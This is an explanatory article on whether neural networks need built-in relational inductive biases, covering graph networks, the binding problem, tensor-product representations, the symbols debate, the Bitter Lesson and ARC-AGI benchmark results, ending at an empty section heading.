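# Relational inductive biases in deep learning: do neural networks need explicit objects and relations?

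## Inductive bias and the binding problem

A relational inductive bias is an assumption, built into a machine-learning method before training, about which parts of an input may influence one another. The debate over such assumptions concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) argued that networks need strong relational assumptions. In their view, people understand the world as objects and the relations between them, and handle unfamiliar situations by recombining what they know about familiar things, so a network that is to do the same should compute over objects and relations explicitly.

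Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had achieved most of its successes by building in as little structure as possible and relying on cheap data and computing. The dispute is therefore partly an empirical one about which of these notions networks learn without built-in structure, and how much data and computing that takes. The word "need" also covers claims of different strength. Built-in structure is useful if a network learns better or from fewer examples with it. It is needed in practice if no feasible amount of data and computing makes up for its absence, and necessary in principle if no amount at all would.

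### Inductive bias

Many different functions are compatible with a finite set of examples, so a learning method needs something other than the data, called its inductive bias, to determine which one it returns. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates this with curve fitting. The data points come from a degree-3 polynomial, with a little random noise added to each. A degree-8 curve has nine adjustable coefficients, compared with four for a degree-3 curve, so it can bend towards the noise in each point. As a result, it fits the training points more closely but predicts new points worse.

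Considering only cubics is an inductive bias that makes the model less flexible but reduces the number of examples it needs. Without noise, four points determine a cubic, while a degree-8 curve needs nine. But a cubic can turn at most twice, so if the true curve turned six times, even a million points would not produce a good fit. Battaglia and colleagues likewise warn that mismatched biases can hurt performance by imposing constraints that are too strong.

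A bias can also favour some solutions without ruling out others. For example, one can keep all nine coefficients but penalize large values, so that the coefficients stay small unless the data outweigh the penalty. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls such preferences soft inductive biases, and argues that a fully flexible model with the right soft biases makes hard restrictions unnecessary. The training procedure itself may supply some of them. As Vardi notes, gradient-based training (which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error) seems to favour solutions that generalize, even in networks with more weights than training examples. A network without built-in objects therefore still has inductive biases, though it lacks an explicit one towards objects.

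### Entities, relations and the standard layers

Battaglia and colleagues base their account on three terms. An *entity* is an element with attributes, such as a ball with a size and a mass. A *relation* is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than". Relations can have their own attributes ("more than X times heavier than") and can depend on context. For example, a stone accelerates faster than a feather when both fall in air, but not in a vacuum. A *rule* is a function that maps entities and relations to other entities and relations, such as a comparison that takes two balls and returns whether one is heavier than the other. A relational inductive bias is any inductive bias that constrains how entities interact in the learning process, though they acknowledge that this is not a precise, formal definition.

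Ordinary network layers already have such constraints. A fully connected layer computes each output by taking a weighted sum of all the inputs and applying a simple non-linear function. A stack of these layers is a *multilayer perceptron*. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. A recurrent layer processes a sequence step by step, updating a running summary, the hidden state, at each step.

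| Layer | Entities | What interacts | What the layer reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Individual units | Every input with every output | Nothing |
| Convolutional | Grid elements, such as pixels | Close neighbours | One kernel at every position |
| Recurrent | Inputs and hidden states at each time step | Each step with the step before it | One update function at every step |

To turn a 32-by-32 grid of numbers into another grid of the same size, a fully connected layer uses 1,048,576 weights, while a convolution with a 3-by-3 kernel uses nine. The fully connected layer could in principle reproduce the convolution exactly, so the convolution only restricts which functions the layer can represent. This restriction suits photographs, where nearby pixels vary together and an edge looks much the same in one corner as in another. Stacking convolutional layers adds a bias towards hierarchy,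 because information from distant parts of the image is combined only after several layers. In the graph network, the building block that Battaglia and colleagues proposed, the input specifies which entities interact.

Reuse produces two kinds of symmetry. A function f is *invariant* to a transformation T if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged: f(Tx) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if the output undergoes the same transformation: f(Tx) = T f(x). A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts. If a cat in a photograph moves three pixels to the right, so does the layer's output, except at the edges of the image. Averaging that output over all positions makes the result invariant to the shift. Battaglia and colleagues use "translation invariance" loosely for both.

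Reordering is the transformation that matters most for objects, because the objects in a scene have no natural order. Battaglia and colleagues use the example of a solar system. Suppose a network must predict the centre of mass of ten planets from a list of their masses and positions. The list has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all with the same answer, and a multilayer perceptron that has learned the answer for one ordering may have to learn it again for another. If the network instead applies one shared function to each planet and sums the results, its prediction cannot depend on the order of the list, a property called *permutation invariance*.

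Predicting where each planet will be a moment later requires accounting for the pull of every planet on every other. If xᵢ is the current state of planet i, its new state can be written as f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)), where g computes the pull of planet j on planet i and f computes the new state from the current state and the summed pulls. The same g is used for every pair. Reordering the planets in the input reorders the predictions in the same way, so this function is *permutation equivariant*.

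### Tokens and self-attention

Most current large models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on *tokens*, vectors that each represent one piece of the input, such as a word or word fragment in text. Its central operation, self-attention, updates each token with information from the others.

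1. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token by three learned matrices.
2. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token. A large product marks a good match.
3. It divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one.
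4. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension, d. Very large scores would make the softmax's gradients tiny, and training would stall. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel because a single weighted average blurs together information that separate heads can keep apart.

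Self-attention by itself is permutation equivariant, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would yield the same three vectors in a different order. Transformers therefore add a vector encoding position to each token.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the same architecture to images. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, so a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The patches follow a regular grid, regardless of where objects begin and end. Apart from this division into patches, the model starts with almost no information about two-dimensional space and has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

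Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks that needed similar amounts of computation on subsets of a collection of 303 million images, then tested how well a simple linear classifier could sort images using each network's output. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than its convolutional counterpart with 9 million training images, but better with 90 million or more. The convolutional bias helped on the smaller set, but the more flexible transformer did not need it once it had enough examples. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed the patches and made every pixel a token, and their transformers still performed well at classification and image generation. Using pixels takes far more computation, because a 224-by-224 image then has 50,176 tokens and attention must score about 2.5 billion pairs, compared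 with 38,416 pairs with patches.

These results concern locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are most relevant to each other, and do not necessarily carry over to objects. A classifier can often identify the main object in a photograph from its colours and textures, without representing which colour goes with which shape.

### The binding problem

Keeping track of which properties belong to which object is called *binding*, and it is hard for a network that represents things as vectors. Suppose four numbers record whether a scene contains red, blue, a square and a circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). The obvious way to represent both together is to add them, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). But a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the two scenes have the same code, no later layer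 can distinguish them, however large or well trained it is.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces this "superposition catastrophe" to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961, and argues that a broader inability to bind information causes many of networks' failures to generalize as people do. It divides the problem into segregation (separating raw input into entities), representation (keeping each entity's features together and apart from those of others) and composition (relating the entities to infer and predict). The coloured shapes illustrate only representation, since the example assumes that the two objects are already separated.

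People make binding errors too. Under time pressure, a person shown a green square and a red circle may report a red square, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always detected a green circle among red ones. When asked whether a display of red Ls and green Ts also contained a green L, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and less often with more. Campbell and colleagues interpret such errors as a side effect of representing a feature such as "red" in the same way for every object, which helps a network handle red objects it has never seen but also lets objects interfere with one another.

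Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a remedy that keeps the shared codes: multiply before adding. The tensor product of two vectors (for two vectors, the same thing as the outer product) contains every product of an element of one with an element of the other. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and likewise square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The product of a colour and a shape is a two-by-two matrix with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. A red square puts a 1 in the red row under "square" and zeros everywhere else. Adding the matrices of the two objects in each scene gives:

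| Scene | Features added | Red row (square, circle) | Blue row (square, circle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square and red circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The matrices for the two scenes differ, and a simple operation called unbinding recovers a shape's color from each. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square" gives (1, 0), red, for the first scene and (0, 1), blue, for the second.

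With codes this simple, the matrix just has one unit for each combination of colour and shape. The method becomes useful when the codes are patterns spread over many units. Let square be (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). A red square and a blue circle now add up to a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), in which no single entry stands for any object. Multiplying this matrix by half the square vector, (½, ½), still returns (1, 0), the code for red. In general, one set of vectors encodes *fillers* (here colours) and another the *roles* they fill (here shapes). Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, states the condition for exact recovery: the role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and each role must have only one filler.

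In this scheme, nested structures such as sentences require products of products, which grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, calculated that a tree with five levels of embedding would take 24,300,000 units, assuming ten units for each filler and three for each role.

Another way to avoid the binding problem is to give each object its own vector, as architectures such as Slot Attention do. Vision Transformers partly do this by giving each image patch a vector. A red square in one patch and a blue circle in another start with separate vectors, but attention outputs are weighted sums, so features from different objects can still be superposed in one vector. Conversely, when one object covers twenty patches, nothing in the input marks those twenty vectors as belonging to the same object.

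### Senses of identity

That difficulty concerns identity, a word that covers several relations. *Belonging* holds between parts of one object, such as the handle and rim of a mug. *Sameness* holds between two items that match, such as two mugs from one set. *Persistence* is being the same individual at different times, as when the mug on the desk this morning is the one that stood there last night. One of these relations can hold without another. Two perfectly matching mugs are still two objects, and a chipped and repainted mug is still the same mug, even though it no longer matches its former self.

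Marcus describes an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino that tested whether children identify an individual by tracking it over time or by matching its features. Sorrentino showed three-year-olds a stuffed bear in a colourful bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib, and put the bib on a second, otherwise identical bear in the original place. When asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear, although the second now matched Zavy's original appearance and location more closely. Marcus gave the task to a multilayer perceptron, which responded more strongly to the second bear because it had learned only the features present when Zavy was named, including the bib.

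Marcus used such cases to distinguish *individuals*, such as Felix, from *kinds*, such as cats. Someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog sees three legs most of the times they see a dog, but still believes that dogs typically have four, because they count individual dogs rather than sightings. A perceptron whose input units stand for properties cannot count individuals this way. If two horses share all the properties that the units represent, they activate the same units, so the network cannot distinguish one horse from the other, or either from the pair. Stronger activation for two horses does not help if activation strength already represents confidence, since two dimly seen horses would look like one seen clearly. Adding a unit labelled "Felix" does not solve the problem, because something must still switch that unit on for Felix in disguise and leave it off for his double.

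A tensor product of colour and shape binds the two features but does not distinguish between objects that share both. Two red squares give the red-square cell of the matrix a value of 2, and when one of them moves, the matrix does not record which. Binding the features to individual objects requires a further role, such as a location or a label for each object.

In *Cognitive Architecture*, the book's opening chapter, Marcus hypothesizes that the mind represents abstract relations between variables, has recursively structured representations, and distinguishes individuals from kinds. Marcus stresses that each of these three hypotheses could be true or false independently of the others. The criticism applies only to standard multilayer perceptrons. Nearly two decades later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus still found that most neural-network research avoided anything like a database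 record for each individual, which would let a system track that individual's properties as they change.

### Probes and causal interventions

A transformer has no labelled record for a property such as "red", so researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for a given input, to find out whether it represents the property anyway. The most common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a square in the image is red. Researchers run the trained network on many images, keeping its weights fixed, and train the probe on the stored activations. If the probe succeeds on images it was not trained on, a simple calculation can extract the property from the activations.

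A probe's result depends on the property being tested and on the power of the probe. From the added code (1, 1, 1, 1), a probe can detect that the scene contains something red and that it contains a square, but no probe can detect whether the square is red, because both scenes have the same code. A probe for single features can therefore be perfectly accurate on a network that binds nothing. A large probe may also compute the property itself from simpler features, so researchers prefer small, usually linear probes.

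A probe can accurately read information from a network that the network does not use. For example, a layer might have two activations, one that encodes shape and one that encodes colour. If the next layer gives the colour activation a weight of zero, a probe can still read colour without error, but colour has no effect on the output. Real networks can contain such unused information because colour is present in the input, and training does not necessarily erase it when the task does not require it.

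A *causal intervention* directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher edits an activation, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the two-number example, switching the colour activation from red to blue would not change the output, which would show that the network does not use the colour information.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, carried out interventions of this kind on bindings. They trained an explicit tensor-product model to approximate a network's internal vectors. This model has a vector for each filler and each role, and applies a linear transformation to the sum of the filler-role products. They then replaced the network's vectors with the model's and let the network finish its computation. Behaviour stayed largely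 the same in networks trained to manipulate lists and in language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The approximation also held for combinations absent from the tensor-product model's training data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when the data contained the word only in other roles.

McCoy and colleagues used the fitted tensor-product structure to edit a model's representation of a sentence. After the model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they kept the same words and changed only the role of "clever", from adjective of the subject to adjective of the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They found tensor-product structure in seven language models, though they examined only one, GPT-OSS-20b, at length. Nobody had designed these networks to form tensor products, so the result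 counts against the claim that binding must be built in by hand. However, the result concerns text, which is already divided into words when the model receives it, whereas an image is not already divided into objects.

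## The 2018 argument, premise by premise

Whether such learned bindings count against Battaglia and colleagues depends on how strong their claim was. They suggested that relational inductive biases are "an essential ingredient for human-like intelligence", which sounds like a claim of necessity. But they didn't prove that a network without them must fail, and they described their paper as part position paper, part review and part unification. Most of the evidence they cited concerns how well graph networks generalize. For example, a network trained to predict a physical system one step ahead could simulate thousands of steps, and it also worked on systems with half or twice as many bodies. These results suggest that built-in structure is useful, but not whether a network could learn to do the same without it.

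### The older dispute over symbols

The argument grew out of a dispute about language and thought. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique of connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind through networks of simple connected units. Connectionism was gaining ground partly because, as *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks* recounts, researchers had found that areas of the cortex with different functions have very similar neuronal structure. This encouraged the belief that the connections between neurons would explain thought.

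Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to connectionism on the grounds that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system, which applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, has this property by construction, because a rule that accepts one noun as the chaser accepts the other too. A neural network may have it or lack it, depending on its weights. So even if some networks were systematic, connectionism would not explain why people always are. And if a network became systematic by implementing a symbolic system, connectionism would describe only how that system is implemented.

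According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, connectionists commonly replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn either by showing that specialized networks could be more systematic than the two had claimed, or by arguing that people are less systematic than they had claimed. Battaglia and colleagues count Smolensky's tensor products and Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* among the constructive responses.

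In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues updated the criticism for deep learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models out of reusable parts, starting from an early grasp of physical objects and other people's goals. Lake also co-wrote *Whither symbols*, which argues that modern networks have undermined much of the older case for symbols.

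### The argument in five steps

Battaglia and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. The world consists of entities and relations, or at least people understand it that way.
2. People deal with new situations by recombining parts and rules that they already know.
3. Recombining takes computations that keep entities distinct and reuse the same rules for all of them.
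4. No standard layer, whether fully connected, convolutional or recurrent, handles arbitrary relations between entities.
5. A designer can build in the structure of entities and relations and leave their content for the network to learn.

Battaglia et al. conclude that a network should have strong relational inductive biases in its architecture if it is to generalize as people do, and they propose the graph network as a way to supply those biases.

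### Do people think in parts?

The words "or at least" in the opening premise leave open whether the world itself consists of separate things that interact, or only human understanding has that structure. If the world does, a model with the same structure should predict it well. If only human understanding does, such a model will resemble human thought, but a differently organized one might predict just as well. Battaglia and colleagues quote the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that a mental model works because its relational structure is similar to that of the process it imitates.

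Parts of the world do not divide so neatly. When a vase breaks, the node representing it should become several nodes, and Battaglia and colleagues listed this kind of change as an unsolved problem for graph networks. English verbs are another awkward case, since "walked" follows a general rule, "slept", "kept" and "wept" share a pattern that covers only a few verbs, and "went" follows no rule. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the connectionist view that networks are effective on so many problems because they are flexible enough to learn both regular and irregular structure. Battaglia and colleagues rejected the idea that structure and flexibility are incompatible. The nodes and edges of a graph network are fixed in kind, but each carries a vector that can encode irregularities.

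Griffiths and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the *implementation* level concerns how these are physically realized. For example, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular bird flies. Likewise, a symbolic description can be right about the problem people solve but wrong about how they solve it.

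Newton's law of gravity refers to pairs of planets, but a network could predict the planets' paths without computing anything for each pair. So the premise that the world is relational does not by itself imply that a good model must compute relations. Battaglia and colleagues can respond with a weaker claim that experiments can test, which is that a model whose structure matches the problem needs fewer examples to reach the solution.

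The premise about recombination is easier to accept. Someone who has never been to San Diego can plan to fly there and eat at an Indian restaurant, because each part of the plan is familiar. But people recombine less reliably than this example suggests. Many accept the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although it is invalid, because they know the conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with language models' logical reasoning in the same way. In some experiments, networks trained on many related tasks matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people used heuristics that departed from the rules. These findings are a bigger problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn, who treated systematicity as a basic property of thought, than for Battaglia and colleagues, who need only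 assume that people recombine often and usefully.

### Representing a solution and learning it

The claim that recombining requires distinct entities and shared rules seems to conflict with the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. So for any law governing the ten planets in the earlier example, some perceptron predicts their movements almost perfectly without treating them as separate entities.

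The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Suppose a perceptron has input units for ten planets, but every training example contains only nine, so the units for the tenth are always zero. Gradient-based training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights from the tenth planet's units keep their random initial values. When a tenth planet appears, it affects the prediction in an arbitrary way. A network that applies one shared function to every planet avoids this problem because it treats the tenth planet as it learned to treat the other nine.

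Sharing one function across all pairs of objects also gives it more training examples. If four balls are all joined to one another by springs, each ball is pulled by the other three, so one scene provides 4 × 3 = 12 examples of how one ball pulls on another, as Battaglia and colleagues point out. A thousand such scenes would give the shared function 12,000 examples, while a perceptron that takes the whole scene as input would get 1,000.

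Both calculations concern how many examples a network needs in order to learn. If the training data included scenes with ten planets, in many different orders, the perceptron's weights would no longer be stuck, and enough examples could bring it close to the right answer. The argument therefore supports the view that shared rules are useful, but it would show that they are needed in practice only where the extra examples are impossible to get.

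Training can also produce a bias that the architecture lacks. Griffiths and colleagues report that newer architectures alone did not make networks systematic, even when the training data followed perfectly systematic rules. *Meta-learning*, in which a network practises on a long series of small learning problems, did help. One problem might show that "dax" means a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "wif fep" three green dots, and then ask for the meaning of "dax fep". The next problem gives the words new meanings, so memorizing them does not help, and the network does better if it learns to work out what each word contributes. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on problems of this kind in 2023, and it learned to recombine words much as people do.

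Griffiths and colleagues illustrate how such practice creates an inductive bias. If the correct categories in a series of image problems always depend on shape, the network learns to categorise by shape in the next problem too. If the test labels are reversed so that they depend on colour, the same network acquires a bias towards colour. This is a real inductive bias for the new problem, but it came from earlier data rather than from a designer. Recombination may well require something like distinct entities and shared rules, but that does not mean someone has to build them in.

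### Where the entities come from

The fourth premise was true of the three kinds of layer that Battaglia and colleagues compared. But the transformer was already a year old, and its self-attention lets any token interact with any other through the same learned matrices. Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the transformer paper, was one of Battaglia's 26 coauthors, and they described self-attention as a variant of their own framework. Griffiths and colleagues compare it to memory addressing in a computer, because information at one position can direct the model to another. The component that Battaglia and colleagues wanted was about to become standard, but in models that nobody had designed around objects.

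Deciding what the nodes of a graph should be is a harder problem. In a molecule, atoms are the nodes and chemical bonds are the edges. A photograph has no ready-made set of nodes and edges. One can make every image patch a node and connect all of them, but Battaglia and colleagues acknowledged that the patches may not match the true entities, and that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. They also acknowledged that no single method could yet "reliably extract discrete entities from sensory data".

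This admission limits the fifth premise, that structure can be built in while its content is learned. In a graph network, the designer decides that there are nodes, edges and shared functions, and training determines what the functions compute. Neither step determines which parts of an image belong to which node, so someone has to supply that division with the data, or another mechanism has to learn it. Battaglia and colleagues replied that several groups were working on such mechanisms and that a solution would make much more powerful reasoning possible. In 2018 that was still a hope, so for images their argument covered only what a network should do with objects once it had them.

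### The bitter lesson

The following year, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to building in any structure at all. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had proved the most effective by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant. Building in human knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help for the length of a typical project. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he lists objects and symmetries among the ideas that researchers should leave for systems to discover.

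Battaglia and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They called trading data efficiency for flexibility "a rational choice" when data and computing are cheap, and they noted that networks had succeeded at machine translation without explicit grammatical trees. But they thought generalization beyond the training data was a separate problem that more data of the same kind would not solve.

Sutton's lesson generalizes from history and does not specify how much structure is too much. The vision networks that overtook hand-built methods still had convolution built in, as Sutton mentions in the essay. Using one function for every pair of objects is also a far weaker assumption than a list of principles for playing good chess, and a network built on it can still grow with the available computation. On the other hand, the Vision Transformer's success with large training sets fits Sutton's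 pattern, since the convolutional assumption helped only while images were scarce.

The lesson also depends on data growing along with computation. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human language learner experiences roughly 10 to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Models trained on a human-sized amount are much less capable. This matters little where text is plentiful, but in a field where each example requires a laboratory experiment, a built-in assumption that reduces the number of examples needed by 90% may determine whether a network is usable.

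### Four places for explicit structure

People who disagree about whether networks need "explicit" objects and relations often have different things in mind. Three balls joined by springs can illustrate four of them:

| Where the structure is | What is explicit | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The network has one vector for each ball and applies one function to every spring | Read the network's design |
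| Input format | The data list the balls and which springs join them | Look at the data |
| Learned activations | A network that receives only video forms a separate code for each ball | Use probes and causal interventions |
| Written reasoning | A model writes down rules or a program about the balls | Change a rule and see whether the answer changes |

Either of these can occur without the other. For example, a plain perceptron may receive a list of separate balls and springs but mix them all together in its first layer. A slot-based network may reserve a vector for each object, yet use one of those vectors to represent half a ball and some background.

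Battaglia and colleagues drew a conclusion about architecture, writing of "specific architectural assumptions" that guide a network towards entities and relations. In practice their graph networks often relied on the input format as well, because someone had to specify the nodes. Yet the premises about human thought and recombination require only that a network carry out the right kind of computation, and learned activations could be enough for that. To support a conclusion about architecture, the argument needs a further assumption that Battaglia and colleagues did not defend separately: networks without built-in structure will not learn such computations, or will need an unacceptable amount of resources to do so. Standard layers do not guarantee these computations, but that is not evidence that training cannot produce them.

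For text, the bindings that McCoy and colleagues found in language models are evidence against this assumption. But much of the structure in those models may come from the training data. Griffiths and colleagues stress that successful networks learn from material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code, and think this training is probably critical. Networks that learn from child-sized amounts of text, or from video recorded from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. It is unclear whether a network could acquire them with less training on symbolic material.

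### How the diagnosis has aged

In 2018 Battaglia and colleagues listed what deep learning found difficult: complex language and scenes, reasoning about structured data, transfer beyond the training conditions, and learning from small amounts of experience. The claim about language has held up worst. Even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was productive in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure not found in its training data.

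François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure transfer and learning from few examples. In each ARC-AGI-2 task, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The tasks avoid specialist knowledge but assume some basic concepts, including that of an object. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best system scored 24 per cent on the hidden tasks. A year later, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed 85 per cent.

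ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

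| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | Not given |

The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard set-up it carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. With GPT-6 Astra, reducing reasoning effort lowered the standard score from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent but hardly affected the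 score with the adapter. Much of the apparent failure to work out new rules therefore probably came from forgetting them.

Such scores are hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning cannot generalize to new rule systems without an architecture designed around objects and relations. OpenAI has not published enough detail about Astra's architecture to rule out built-in structure of this kind. The contest entries are more open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

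The programs and notes this system writes are nevertheless full of explicit structure. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write programs that transform the grid, test them, and pass the results to another agent for revision. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. A program with the instruction "for every closed shape, fill the inside with red" keeps the shapes distinct and applies one rule to all of them. Battaglia and colleagues thought recombination required this. They also noted that graphs are poorly suited to recursion and conditional repetition, and suggested programs as a promising alternative. The systems of 2026 are closer to that suggestion than to the graph network.

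GPT-6 Astra behaves similarly. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that systems need symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The vindication is partial because, although Astra does write symbolic models, they appear in its written reasoning, and we cannot infer from that whether anyone built symbolic machinery into the network.

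Symbols alone have not been enough for high scores. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2 with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. Faisal also mentions a small neural network with 76 million weights and no prior training that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. The task sets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but all three are far below those of systems that start from a large pretrained model. Sutton's lesson has held up well on this test, though the large models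 do much of their work by writing the kind of structure Sutton advised researchers not to build in.

### Grids and photographs

ARC-AGI provides much less evidence about scenes, the remaining item on the 2018 list, because its inputs are already symbolic. An ARC-AGI-2 grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, each with one of ten values. *Sensi* (2026) describes each ARC-AGI-3 frame as one or more grids of up to 64 by 64 cells, where each cell is a whole number from 0 to 15 that stands for a colour.

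In such a grid, all the cells of a plain red block contain the same number. A few lines of code can therefore find the block by starting from one cell and adding neighbours with the same number until none are left. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes the general point that a program can compute connections, enclosures and symmetries directly from the grid, with no learned weights. Some puzzles are harder because an object has two colours or lies partly behind another, but the value of each visible cell is still exact.

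The same procedure fails on a photograph of a white mug in front of a white wall. Light and shadow give neighbouring pixels on the mug slightly different values, so a search for identical values would break the mug into fragments. If the search tolerates small differences, it may cross the mug's faint edge into the wall and still stop at a blue stripe painted round the middle. To separate the mug from the wall, a system needs built-in or learned information about what makes parts belong together. A high ARC score is not evidence that a system can do this.

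High scores show that a system can infer unfamiliar rules and apply them to new arrangements once the entities are easy to obtain. Even then, the format of the input may matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits models on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. The claim rests on an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening level of one game with the grid presented in four formats. One compact format lists only the cells that have changed, which can hide the connection between a switch and an icon that it alters on the far side of the screen. The model made only one attempt with each format, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it concerns a case where the model received every cell value without error. Griffiths and colleagues note that, with photographs, models that handle both images and text still sometimes attach a property to the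 wrong object.

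## Relations in the architecture: graph networks and attention

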